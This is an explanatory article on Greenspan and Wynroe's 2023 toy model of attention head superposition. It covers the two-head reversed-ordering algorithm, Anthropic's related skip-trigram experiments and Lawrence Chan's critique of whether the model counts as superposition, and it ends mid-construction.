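# The OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition

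## What question about attention heads did the post take up?

*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* (2023) is a short research post by Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe, published on 29 August on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites that carry a lot of AI safety research. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks. The post studies a very small transformer, the type of model behind modern language models. This transformer has two attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to the current one, and it has to solve a task whose answer depends on two earlier tokens at once. The post responded to a toy model that the AI company Anthropic had published in May 2023, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* cited the post in January 2024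 as one of two outside investigations of the subject.

The project began in Neel Nanda's stream of SERI MATS (the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ML Alignment Theory Scholars program), which pairs people new to AI safety research with mentors. Greenspan and Wynroe first planned to study a real language model, GPT-2 small. Researchers at Redwood Research had mapped the heads it uses to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Several of these are "name mover" heads, which all seem to copy the right name to the output, and Greenspan and Wynroe wanted to know whether some combination of them was the real unit. They found the task awkward because it was simple enough to call for a single feature (name moving) but complicated enough to have others hidden inside it, so they built a toy model instead.

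### Heads as pairs of tables

At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. An attention head contributes to the logits at the destination token's position by drawing on source tokens at that position or earlier ones.

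*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attention head performs two separable operations. The QK circuit determines how much each destination token attends to each source token. The OV circuit determines what the head writes to the output when it attends to a given source token. In a model with a single attention layer, both are lookup tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. An OV table has about 2.5 billion entries for a real vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but only 144 for a toy vocabulary of twelve. If the toy model's embeddings are one-hot (each token gets its own dimension), a researcher can more or less read the tables off the weights.

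Written out for a destination token $d$ and source tokens $s$, the heads' contribution is

$$\text{logits}(d) = \sum_{h}\sum_{s} A^{h}_{d,s}\; OV^{h}[s], \qquad A^{h}_{d,s} = \frac{e^{QK^{h}[d,s]}}{\sum_{s'} e^{QK^{h}[d,s']}}$$

Here $h$ runs over the heads, $QK^{h}[d,s]$ is one entry of a head's QK table, and $OV^{h}[s]$ is a row of its OV table, with one number for each possible next token. (There is also a direct path from the current token to the output, which handles two-token statistics such as "Obama" after "Barack".) The heads work independently and their outputs add up, so one head can reinforce or cancel another's output. Within each head, the attention weights $A$ are positive and sum to 1, so more attention to one token means less for the others.

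The natural way to describe such a model is as a collection of skip-trigrams, rules of the form [A] … [B] → [C] that predict C when the current token is B and A came earlier. The QK table links B to A, and the OV table links A to C. No table links B to C, and this causes errors. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at" and writes the same output in both cases, so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They found errors like this frequently in small trained models.

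### Superposition, for neurons and then for heads

The term superposition comes from work on how networks store features, which are properties of the input that a network represents as directions in its activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used it for networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. Its toy model compressed a list of features $x$ into a shorter list $h = Wx$ and was trained to recover the original as $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the model represented only the two most important features, at right angles to each other, when features were active most of the time. When features were sparse, meaning that each was zero on most inputs, the model represented more of them, at closer angles.

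Representing five features in two dimensions causes interference. Five directions spaced evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, so turning on one feature gives each neighbour a value of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) instead of zero. A slightly negative $b$ followed by the ReLU can remove an error of that size, and if neighbouring features are rarely active together, the model gains more from representing the extra features than it loses to interference. Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, though polysemanticity can have other causes.

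Attention head superposition is the idea that a layer could do something similar with its heads, carrying out more attention behaviours than it has heads by spreading the behaviours across them. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, give a made-up example with two heads, X and Y, and three contexts, A, B and C, each needing a different output. Head X is active in contexts A and B, and writes +1 to output A, +2 to B and −2 to C. Head Y is active in contexts A and C, and writes +1 to A, −2 to B and +2 to C. In context A both heads are active, so their effects on B and C cancel and output A is highest at +2. In context B only X is active, so output B is highest at +2, with A at +1. In context C only Y is active, so output C is highest at +2, again with A at +1. The two heads therefore handle three tasks, but with interference from the unneeded +1 on A in contexts B and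 C.

Studying one of these heads alone would give a confusing picture. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda thought the name mover heads might be a real case, with one name mover spread across several heads. That would also explain the puzzling "negative" name movers, which make the right name less likely. They would be part of the same unit, rather than an anti-circuit that the model had learned on top of the original circuit.

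### Anthropic's OV-incoherent task

Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan had introduced the idea in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a set of early results that the team asked readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. They trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens, drawn uniformly except that certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. Mathwin and colleagues later replicated this data in *Gated Attention Blocks*. One of their sequences, for the rule [0] … [1] → [6], is 11, 5, 4, 2, 6, 10, 1, 0, 9, 1, 6. The token after the first 1 is random because no 0 comes before it, while the second 1 comes after a 0 and is followed by a 6.

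Jermyn and his co-authors chose OV-incoherent rules, their term for rules that share a source token but need different outputs for different destination tokens. An example is the pair [0] … [1] → [4] and [0] … [2] → [5]. If a single head gives all its attention to [0], it writes the same OV row whether the current token is [1] or [2]. If that row adds 10 to the logits of both 4 and 5, the model gives them equal probability every time. Raising the logit of 4 further would help after [1] but hurt equally after [2]. This is the same problem as "keep … at mind", and here one of the two tokens the head boosts is always wrong.

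When there were more of these incompatible rules than heads, the trained models still represented them, and each rule seemed to involve at least two heads. Anthropic took this to be superposition across heads and warned that a researcher who interprets one head in isolation may be looking at a misleading fragment. The evidence was a set of diagrams showing which tokens attend to which and how each head then changes the logits. The diagrams were readable for a few rules but quickly became too complicated with more.

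### The July correction

Two months later, Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah returned to the subject in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023). They said they had not understood the model's algorithm in May, but now did after studying a simpler version with two heads.

Head 0 attends from the current token to itself. It raises the logit of whatever would be correct if a [0] had come earlier, so it raises the logit of 4 at [1] and of 5 at [2]. It does this whether or not there was a [0].

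Head 1 attends to [0] if the sequence contains one, and otherwise to the current token. Its OV row for [0] is blank, so attending there adds nothing. Its rows for [1] and [2] are the exact negatives of head 0's, so when it attends to the current token it cancels head 0's output.

With a strength of 10 for each push (the number is only for illustration), the cases come out like this:

| Current token | [0] earlier? | Head 0 writes | Head 1 writes | Total |
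|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1] | yes | +10 on 4 | nothing | +10 on 4 |
| [2] | yes | +10 on 5 | nothing | +10 on 5 |
| [1] | no | +10 on 4 | −10 on 4 | 0 everywhere |
| [2] | no | +10 on 5 | −10 on 5 | 0 everywhere |

In a vocabulary of twelve tokens, if the right completion has a logit of 10 and the other tokens have logits of 0, its probability is about 99.95%. If all the logits are 0, each token has a probability of 1/12, which is also correct because the next token is random when there is no [0].

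Head 1 switches between two behaviours depending on whether there is a [0]. Suppose its QK table gives [0] a score of 20, the current token a score of 10 and every other token a score of 0. If there is a [0], softmax puts more than 99.99% of the attention on it. If there isn't, nearly all the attention goes to the current token. Because attention has to sum to 1, the current token gets most of it only when [0] is missing, so head 1's output carries information about the absence of [0]. A list of skip-trigrams has no entry for "do this if [0] is absent", which may be part of why people thinking in skip-trigrams found the algorithm hard to see.

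The construction can also handle a third rule, such as [0] … [3] → [6], with one more row in each OV table and no further head. Anthropic reported that two heads are enough to model a large number of OV-incoherent skip-trigrams with zero loss. This removes most of the support for the May interpretation, which was that the model must be compressing because there were more skip-trigrams than heads. The two heads have only two tasks between them, which are to guess the completion and to cancel that guess if there was no [0].

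In the trained models, however, Anthropic observed that the heads divided the skip-trigrams between them, each taking a subset, rather than one head guessing and the other cancelling. In the replication by Mathwin and colleagues, too, the heads did not seem to give the shared source token full attention, and the team did not investigate what they did instead. The two-head algorithm therefore proves that the task never required more than two heads, but it is weaker evidence about what any particular trained model does.

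Conerly, Jermyn and Olah ended their July note by saying they were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description of their example, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space. Greenspan and Wynroe read this as a somewhat firmer retraction than it was. They describe the three as arguing that the example was closer to building high-level features out of low-level ones, because the work was cleanly divided between the heads. Conerly, Jermyn and Olah don't quite say that, and their remark about trained models suggests the opposite.

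### A different kind of missing information

There was now no convincing toy example of a model forced to spread one job over several heads, and Greenspan and Wynroe thought they could find one by changing which information a head lacks. In Anthropic's task, the OV circuit of a head attending to [0] has no access to whether the destination token is [1] or [2]. Greenspan and Wynroe made the destination token the same every time, and made the correct output depend on two source tokens together, in a way that isn't just the sum of their separate effects.

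Greenspan and Wynroe called a task OV-coherent when the destination token is fixed and what a head should copy from one source token depends on another source token. In their version, every sequence with a pattern to learn ends in 0. The right answer might be 3 if the earlier tokens include 1 and 4, but something else if they include 1 and 2. A head that puts all its attention on the 1 has no direct access to the other token. Greenspan and Wynroe claimed that this pushes a model toward heads that attend to different tokens and whose outputs interfere, so that the logits add up on the right answer.

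## How does the two-head model solve its task?

### The task and the model

Greenspan and Wynroe trained their model on noise sequences and signal sequences, both made of whole numbers from 0 to 11. In a noise sequence, every token, including the one the model has to predict, is an independent random draw from 5 to 11, so the best possible prediction gives each of those seven numbers a probability of 1/7. A signal sequence ends in 0 and contains exactly two signal tokens, which are numbers from 1 to 4, such as the 3 and 4 in 6, 3, 9, 4, 0. These two tokens determine the next token, regardless of their order.

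The signal tokens are independent draws as well, so the same one can come up twice. That gives ten possible pairs, six with two different tokens and four doubles, and each pair has its own answer. In the post's two examples, 1 and 4 give 3, and 3 and 3 give 7. The answers come from the same vocabulary as the inputs, which is a bit confusing: the 3 that follows 1 and 4 has nothing to do with the signal token 3. The post calls the assignment arbitrary, but both examples fit the plainest assignment there is, which lists the pairs in order and numbers them from 0:

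| Pair | 1,1 | 1,2 | 1,3 | 1,4 | 2,2 | 2,3 | 2,4 | 3,3 | 3,4 | 4,4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The algorithm is easier to follow if (3,4) stands for the answer to 3 and 4, whichever token that is. One signal token alone always leaves four possible answers. For example, if the sequence contains a 3, the answer could be (1,3), (2,3), (3,3) or (3,4).

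The post's main example is a model with one attention layer, two heads and nothing else between input and output. Each head has a d_head of 5, so it carries five numbers from a source token to the destination. The model has no LayerNorm, a rescaling step found in most transformers, so the heads' outputs add directly in the logits. Its d_model, the length of the vector that the heads read from and write to at each position, is 11, although one-hot embeddings for the twelve tokens from 0 to 11 would need twelve dimensions. The post doesn't explain this discrepancy, which doesn't affect the algorithm.

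### Reversed preference orderings

At the final 0, the first head (H0) puts nearly all its attention on a 2 if the sequence contains one. If there is no 2, it attends to 3, failing that to 4, and failing that to 1. The second head (H1) uses the opposite order: 1, 4, 3, 2. Greenspan and Wynroe call each of these a preference ordering.

A QK circuit can easily implement such an ordering. Only the QK table's row for destination token 0 matters. Suppose, for illustration, that H0's row has a score of 40 for token 2, 30 for 3, 20 for 4, 10 for 1 and 0 for everything else. If the sequence contains a 3 and a 4, softmax gives the 3 about 22,000 times as much attention as the 4. If it contains two 3s and no 2, each 3 gets about half the attention. This has the same effect as full attention on a single 3, because both copies select the same row of the OV table.

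Other researchers have found trained heads whose attention scores rise in similar steps. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer, one-head transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The attention score rose by about 1.24 each time the number increased by 1, so a 40 got about 3.4 times as much attention as a 39. The OV circuit then mostly copied whichever number the head attended to.

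The ordering is part of the problem in that task, but in Greenspan and Wynroe's the four signal tokens are interchangeable, so H0 could use any of the 24 possible orderings equally well, provided that H1 uses the reverse. If attention is all or nothing, H1's ordering must be the exact reverse. Suppose both heads ranked 3 above 4. Both would attend to a 3 whether they were given a 3 and a 4 or two 3s. Their outputs would be identical in the two cases, so the model would have to get one of them wrong. The heads must therefore disagree about every pair of different tokens, which happens only if H1's ordering is the reverse of H0's.

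### Answers by elimination

H0's OV row for 3 is the same whatever else is in the sequence, but H0 attends to a 3 only when there is no 2. In those sequences (2,3) is never the right answer, so the row can leave it out. Similarly, H0's row for 4 can leave out both (2,4) and (3,4). H0 attends to a 1 only if both signal tokens are 1s, so its row for 1 needs only one answer.

Going through both orderings in this way gives the following table:

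| Token attended to | Answers H0 raises | Answers H1 raises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) | (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (1,4) |
| 2 | (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (2,4) | (2,2) |
| 3 | (1,3), (3,3), (3,4) | (2,3), (3,3) |
| 4 | (1,4), (4,4) | (2,4), (3,4), (4,4) |

Each head raises four answers for the token at the top of its ordering, then three, two and one as it goes down. (The post also gives an example in which H0 attends to a 1 and raises all four answers that involve a 1. This describes the head before elimination, since 1 is at the bottom of H0's ordering.)

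Greenspan and Wynroe suggest that heads can in this sense "implicitly copy information from multiple tokens even when attending to a single token". The two-head algorithm that Anthropic described in July 2023 used a simpler form of the same effect, with two levels instead of the four here. In that algorithm, attention to the current token indicated that there was no [0].

In a sequence with a 3 and a 4, H0 attends to the 3 and raises the logits of (1,3), (3,3) and (3,4). H1 attends to the 4 and raises the logits of (2,4), (3,4) and (4,4). Only (3,4) gets an increase from both heads. If each increase is 10, (3,4) ends up with a logit of 20, four wrong answers have 10 and the other seven tokens have 0. Softmax then gives the right answer a probability of about 99.98%.

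With two 3s, H0 again raises (1,3), (3,3) and (3,4), but H1 now also attends to a 3 and raises (2,3) and (3,3). The only answer that both heads raise is (3,3). With two 1s, H0 is at the bottom of its ordering and raises only (1,1), which is also one of the four answers H1 raises.

Doubles are the cases that need elimination. If each head raised all four answers involving its attended token equally, the model would still get 3 and 4 right, because (3,4) is the only answer that involves both. But given two 3s, both heads would raise the same four answers, producing a four-way tie. The tie disappears when H0 leaves out (2,3) and H1 leaves out (1,3) and (3,4), because (3,3) is then the only answer that both heads raise.

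For any pair, H0 attends to the token that is higher in its ordering, and H1 attends to the lower one. H0 then raises every answer whose higher token is the one it attends to, and H1 does the same for the lower token. Only one pair has both that higher token and that lower token, so exactly one answer is raised by both heads. The two heads work like one that finds the largest number and one that finds the smallest.

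Greenspan and Wynroe don't describe the algorithm in these terms, and this description idealises what they found. The logits they plotted are messier than the table, because the heads lower some logits as well as raising others, and by varying amounts. For instance, when H0 attends to a 1, it also slightly raises (3,3), (3,4) and (4,4), none of which involves a 1. The overall pattern still holds, with each head getting more specific as it moves down its ordering.

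The idealised algorithm also depends on there being exactly two signal tokens. It would output (3,3) for a sequence whose only signal token is a single 3, just as it would for a sequence with two 3s. In a sequence with a 1, a 2 and a 3, the heads would attend to the 2 and the 1, and the 3 would have practically no effect. The training data contains no such sequences, so training does not push the model to handle them.

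### Narrower heads and single heads

Greenspan and Wynroe chose a d_head of 5 for their main example because the resulting algorithm is easier to follow. They were surprised that the heads could be as small as a d_head of 1, with two such heads still getting every answer right on a test set containing only signal sequences.

A head with a d_head of 1 can still have a preference ordering, because with a fixed destination token the QK circuit only needs one dimension to give each source token a score. The OV circuit is much more restricted. The head can write only one fixed pattern of logits, and the token it attends to determines the pattern's strength and sign. The head therefore can't produce the table of answers above, which needs a different pattern in each row.

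Two heads of this kind give the model just two numbers from which to pick one of ten answers. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) helps explain how that can work. It studies output layers in models that choose between more classes than they have dimensions. Each class has a vector of weights, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the model's features (plus a constant in some models). Without the constant, a class can never have the highest logit if its vector lies strictly inside the shape made by joining up the other classes' vectors. In the paper's two-dimensional example, three classes' vectors form a triangle, and the fourth class can never have the highest logit because its vector lies inside that triangle.

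If ten vectors all lie on a circle, none is inside the shape formed by the others, so each of the ten answers can have the highest logit. Reversed orderings can then solve the task even with a d_head of 1. Suppose that, depending on which signal token each head attends to, H0 writes its pattern with a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8, and H1 writes its pattern with a strength of 1, 3, 9 or 27. No two combinations of these strengths have the same ratio, so the heads' combined output points in a different direction in the plane for each pair of signal tokens. If each answer's vector has length 1 and points in the direction of its pair, the right answer always has the highest logit.

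This only shows that a solution exists, and a trained model may do something else. The solution works because accuracy depends only on which logit is highest. Having so few dimensions limits the rest of the distribution. For example, Grivas and colleagues show that with four classes and two dimensions, only 12 of the 24 possible rankings can occur.

Some of the narrow models learned a different scheme, which the post calls split attention, where both heads attend to the same tokens but to different degrees. Reversed orderings were "overwhelmingly more common" (the post gives no counts), and split attention appeared only when d_head was below 3. Greenspan and Wynroe found the split-attention models much harder to interpret and thought these models might rely on more complicated solutions for particular contexts. In a later comment on the post, one of them said that the two-head model with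 a d_head of 1 does rely on the ordering and elimination behaviour. The algorithm therefore doesn't seem to switch cleanly at a particular width.

The post explains the threshold by saying that the signal tokens can be stored at right angles to each other once d_head is 3 or more. That can't be quite right, because four directions can all be at right angles only in four or more dimensions. Three dimensions would be enough if one of the tokens had no direction and the head wrote nothing when attending to it, but the post doesn't say whether this happened.

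Four dimensions come up again in another of the post's results, which is that a single head can solve the task if its d_head is at least 4. Greenspan and Wynroe's explanation is that such a head has room for every signal token in a separate dimension, and its OV circuit can map each dimension to the matching answers. A single head can't do this with all-or-nothing attention. It would only ever find the top token of the pair, and even the best guess from that would be right just 7 times in 16. It has to attend to both signal tokens at once. (Four may not be a strict minimum either. If a head gives the two tokens equal attention, the circle construction works in principle with a d_head of 2.)

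A second head is therefore unnecessary at the width used in the main example. According to the same later comment, models with two heads and a d_head of 4 or more still tended to learn the reversed orderings rather than the simpler solution.

### Trading width for heads

Greenspan and Wynroe guessed that there may be a trade-off between the number of heads and the width of each head, though they called the idea "not super crisp". One head that is wide enough can replace two narrow ones in their task, but not in every task. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained one-layer models without LayerNorm on a stripped-down version of the Mary-and-John task that Greenspan and Wynroe first considered. A single head with eight dimensions failed, giving each of the two names a probability of about 50%, while two heads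 with four dimensions each, the same total width, got every case right.

The two heads in that model also divided the task differently. One attended about equally to the first mentions of the two names, and its output was close to the sum of the right and wrong names. The other's output was close to the right name minus the wrong one. Adding the outputs cancels the wrong name and strengthens the right one. Adhikari notes that the separation is imperfect because the second head's output also contains some of the sum. Greenspan and Wynroe's model favors the right answer mainly because two positive contributions to it add up, whereas here cancelling the wrong name matters just as much.

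*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) cites two theoretical results on this question. One is a proof that two narrow heads can solve tasks that one head can't solve however wide it is. The other, by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, is about induction tasks, in which a model has to continue a pattern from earlier in the sequence. To solve these tasks with a one-layer transformer, the number of heads times their width times the numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. This bound allows more of one factor to make up for less of another, which is roughly the trade-off that Greenspan and Wynroe had in mind. The proof about narrow heads shows that extra width can't always make up for having fewer heads.

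### Two names for two kinds of crowding

The results with narrow heads led Greenspan and Wynroe to distinguish two kinds of superposition that might occur at once. In "hierarchical" superposition, heads with reversed orderings share a task. In "bottleneck" superposition, tokens are crowded inside a single head because d_head is too small to give each one its own dimension.

Nanda had already used the second term in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, for superposition in any low-dimensional space that a model uses to pass information from one larger space to another, such as a head's keys, queries and values. This kind of superposition is unsurprising in a language model that has 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 768 dimensions to represent them. Nanda thinks of it as storage, and contrasts it with superposition in neurons, where the model also computes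 with the superposed features.

By this definition, four signal tokens that share one value dimension are a case of bottleneck superposition. The main example has a d_head of 5, which is enough dimensions for all four tokens, so the interaction between its heads isn't a side effect of tokens having to share dimensions within a head. Greenspan and Wynroe described this interaction as heads performing computation in superposition.

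The post does not vary how sparse or important the signal tokens are, and reports only a "pretty poor idea" of how either would affect the results. This gap is significant because the amount of superposition in Anthropic's earlier toy models of features depended on those two properties. Every signal sequence has two signal tokens, and nothing in the task makes one token matter more than another. The post also says its analysis was by no means exhaustive and the model may have other ways of solving the task.

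## Is the model an example of superposition?

Greenspan and Wynroe's two heads share a task, and their outputs interfere. But superposition, as *Toy Models of Superposition* used the word, also involves having more features than dimensions to put them in. In a long comment under the post, Lawrence Chan, who has worked on mechanistic interpretability and at the AI evaluator METR, argues that the two-head model has no shortage of dimensions or anything else. One of the post's authors replied much later, confirmed that Chan had described the task and model correctly, and accepted most of the criticism.

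### A single head that attends to both tokens

Chan pointed out that one head can solve the task with no preference ordering. The head attends equally to the two signal tokens. For each one, its OV circuit raises all four answers that involve that token, and raises the double slightly more. The first four rows below are Chan's table. The last two are sums of those rows, one for a 3 and a 4 and the other for two 3s.

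| Tokens | (1,1) | (1,2) | (1,3) | (1,4) | (2,2) | (2,3) | (2,4) | (3,3) | (3,4) | (4,4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | **4** | 3 |
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | **6** | 4 | 0 |

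For a 3 and a 4, the right answer scores 4 and the runners-up, (3,3) and (4,4), score 3. For two 3s, the right answer scores 6 and the runners-up score 4. Attention weights sum to 1, so a real head would average the two rows rather than add them, which halves every score but leaves the order unchanged. Training can then scale up the whole table. If every entry is 20 times larger, the right answer for a 3 and a 4 leads by 10 after the averaging and has a probability of about 99.99%.

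The 3s in the table could be replaced by any number strictly between 2 and 4. If they were 2s, two 3 tokens would produce the same four-way tie that the two-head model avoids by elimination. If they were 4s, a 3 token and a 4 token would produce a three-way tie between (3,3), (3,4) and (4,4). Chan notes that 3 isn't the best choice, because it gives doubles the bigger lead even though each double comes up only half as often as each pair of different tokens.

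This solution weakens the post's argument for why the heads interact. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* says that its task requires "nonlinear functions of multiple source tokens", and that this pushes the model to spread the work over several heads. Although the right answer depends on both tokens together, the logits can be a sum of one contribution from each token, because only the right answer gets the full benefit of both. The remaining step, picking the largest logit, happens at the output whatever the heads do.

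Chan also suspected that the trained model was doing something close to this, since adding the two heads' OV tables by eye gives a similar table. In the idealised version of the learned algorithm, where each head raises its answers by 1, the two tables do add up to a similar table, with exactly 2 for each double and 1 for the other three answers that involve the token. But a double then gets exactly twice as much as each of the other answers, which is the upper end of the range, where ties appear. If both heads spread their attention equally over a 3 and a 4, then (3,3), (3,4) and (4,4) would tie. That algorithm therefore needs the reversed orderings, even though a different algorithm could do without them.

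Chan's explanation for the orderings is less convincing. Chan says that a d_head of 5 limits each OV table and so introduces errors, which the heads cancel by specialising in opposite directions. But only four rows of the table matter for signal sequences, and four rows never need more than four dimensions, so a d_head of 5 is enough for them.

### One thing in several places

In a comment, Chan asked what Greenspan and Wynroe meant by superposition, since they seemed to use the word interchangeably with polysemanticity. The comment links to Chan's essay on the difference, *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* (2024). Chan uses the word superposition only for cases where features correspond, at least approximately, to directions and there are more features than dimensions.

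The essay's example is a network of width 10,000 in a world with 10 million features. If the network represents only 10 of them, every neuron might still look like a mix of features, but a researcher could hope to find a linear transformation that recovers the 10. If it represents a million, no orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection) can give each feature its own axis, because there are only 10,000 axes. Chan writes mainly about neurons but says most of the points also apply to attention heads, both across heads and within a single one.

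One of the essay's cases of polysemanticity without superposition looks a lot like the two-head model. Chan trained a network with four neurons to multiply two numbers, $x$ and $y$. A natural way to do this uses the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$$

and approximates each square with a few straight-line pieces. A researcher who varied $x$ and $y$ separately would find neurons that respond to both and might call them polysemantic. But the problem has only two dimensions, and there are more neurons than that. The neurons look mixed because the researcher expected $x$ and $y$ to be the units, when the network uses $x+y$ and $x-y$.

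Similarly, H0 looks like a fragment to someone who expects each head to be responsible for whole answers. If H0 finds the signal token that is higher in its ordering and H1 finds the lower one, each head computes one quantity. In the comment, Chan says that each head represents about half of a feature rather than more than one.

The distinction matters in practice because the two situations call for different tools. If a network spreads one feature over several components, to correct errors or for efficiency, linear algebra can often recover it. If the network represents more features than it has dimensions, linear algebra is not enough. The essay warns that people who think they have solved superposition have often solved only the first, easier problem. For example, researchers on disentangled representations almost always assume only a few important variables, usually far fewer than the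 network has dimensions.

Chan concedes that the essay is partly a semantic argument and that it doesn't demonstrate polysemanticity without superposition in a real model. Chan also thinks superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity that researchers see. Greenspan and Wynroe would be right to call their model an example of superposition under a looser meaning of the word. As Jason Gross pointed out to Chan, superposition in quantum mechanics only means that a state is a combination of the states an observer can measure, and nothing has to be overcrowded. Some interpretability researchers use the word similarly loosely for heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), who replace attention layers with thousands of small, sparsely active heads, say that an interaction is in "attention superposition" if the original model spread it across several heads.

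But the post goes beyond this looser meaning when it describes its heads as "performing computation in superposition". To support that claim in the stricter sense, Greenspan and Wynroe would need to say what there is too much of.

### What is there more of than heads?

Chan guessed that the answer was skip-trigrams. The task has ten rules, one for each pair of signal tokens, and the model has two heads. Anthropic had relied on a similar comparison of rules to heads in May 2023, but later found that two heads could handle many of its rules.

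The number of rules a head implements is a poor measure of how much of its capacity it uses. For example, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a head that copies whatever token it attends to implements at least 50,000 skip-trigrams. But copying is one simple operation, and the tokens aren't crowded if the head has enough dimensions to keep them apart. Chan's one-head solution contains 16 rules linking a signal token to an answer, and they fit comfortably into four dimensions. Chan asked whether Greenspan and Wynroe would call it superposition whenever a task needs more skip-trigrams than the model has heads, since such examples are easy to make.

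Another problem is that skip-trigrams can't describe everything a one-layer transformer does. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research showed this with a task that has only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model has to predict the last letter from the first three. Given any one of those three letters alone, T and F are equally likely.

In a pure skip-trigram model, each letter makes a fixed contribution to the logit of T minus the logit of F. Call the contributions of the first two letters $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and let $q$ be the contribution of Q. Getting all four strings right requires

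$$a+c+q>0,\quad b+d+q>0,\quad a+d+q<0,\quad b+c+q<0.$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $a+b+c+d+2q>0$. Adding the last two gives $a+b+c+d+2q<0$, so no set of contributions works.

A one-layer transformer with two heads can do the task easily. In Shlegeris's solution, the first head has an attention score of 100,000 for B, 0 for C and D, and −100,000 for A and Q. If the string starts with B, the head attends to B and writes nothing. If it starts with A, the head attends to the second letter and writes T for C or F for D. The second head has the scores for A and B swapped, so it writes nothing if the string starts with A. If the string starts with B, it writes F for C or T for D.

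Shlegeris was responding to the claim in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that researchers can understand a one-layer model by reading its skip-trigrams off its weights. Chris Olah, one of that paper's authors, replied that he thought of the behaviour as competition between skip-trigrams. He compared it to proteins, which tend to bind to each other but can block one another if one binds more strongly. The binding tendencies are still real and useful to know, and so are the entries in the QK and OV tables. But Olah said he hadn't realised that competition for attention could produce this particular behaviour.

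Both views seem reasonable ways to describe a one-layer model, but neither justifies relying on the count. On Olah's view, a skip-trigram is a pair of table entries whose effect depends on what else is in the sequence. For instance, H0 has an entry that raises (4,4) when the head attends to a 4, but a 2 or a 3 elsewhere in the sequence blocks this effect. We can't tell from the number of such entries whether two heads are enough.

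Unlike Shlegeris's task, Greenspan and Wynroe's can be solved by adding up fixed contributions from each letter, as Chan's table shows, so it is easier in that respect. Their model therefore learned a solution that uses competition for attention, although the task didn't require it. Chan considers this informative in its own right. In a separate comment, LawrenceC cites Greenspan's results, along with some of Anthropic's, as a clear demonstration that even very small trained transformers are not well described as sets of skip-trigrams.

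It is better to count dimensions than heads. In the main example, even one head has enough dimensions for all four signal tokens. If each pair of tokens counts as a feature, there are ten features, and the two heads have ten dimensions in total. Only the number of heads is smaller than the number of features, and one head would have been enough.

### Two heads with one dimension each

The co-author who replied under *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* agreed that the post had been "pretty sloppy/confused" about superposition, and had come to accept Chan's view that interference and distributed representation are not enough to establish it. The co-author had worked out the one-head solution on paper before training any models. Looking back, the co-author was "a lot less impressed" by the work but still found some of the behaviour interesting.

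The author defended the model by citing the results with wide and narrow heads. The wider heads preferred reversed orderings to a simpler solution, which is a real finding about what training favours. If anything, though, it counts against superposition, because a model with spare capacity has no reason to make its features share dimensions. Chan describes something similar in small networks trained on absolute values and on pairwise ANDs (checking whether two inputs are both true). Even when these networks were wide enough to reach zero loss, they didn't end up with one feature per neuron. The essay also cites a workshop paper which found that neurons can become polysemantic by accident, when random initial weights make several features overlap in the same neuron and training then strengthens the overlap. The orderings may have a similar origin, but nobody seems to have tested this.

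The author thinks the problem is less trivial with two heads and a d_head of 1. This model is a better candidate for superposition, because its heads can pass on only two numbers and there are four signal tokens. Chan's table doesn't fit in two dimensions, because its four rows are independent and need four. One number can distinguish four tokens if each has a different value, so Chan was wrong to add that three dimensions are too few even to tell the tokens apart. Chan expected that a model could learn a lower-dimensional approximation of the table, but didn't know how to construct one by hand.

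Neither Chan nor the co-author gives such a construction, but one is fairly easy to find. Give tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 the codes 0, 1, 4 and 6. The ten possible pairs then have ten different sums. Let $s$ be the sum of the codes in the sequence, and let $c$ be the sum that belongs to a particular answer. Set that answer's logit to

$$2cs - c^2 = s^2 - (c-s)^2.$$
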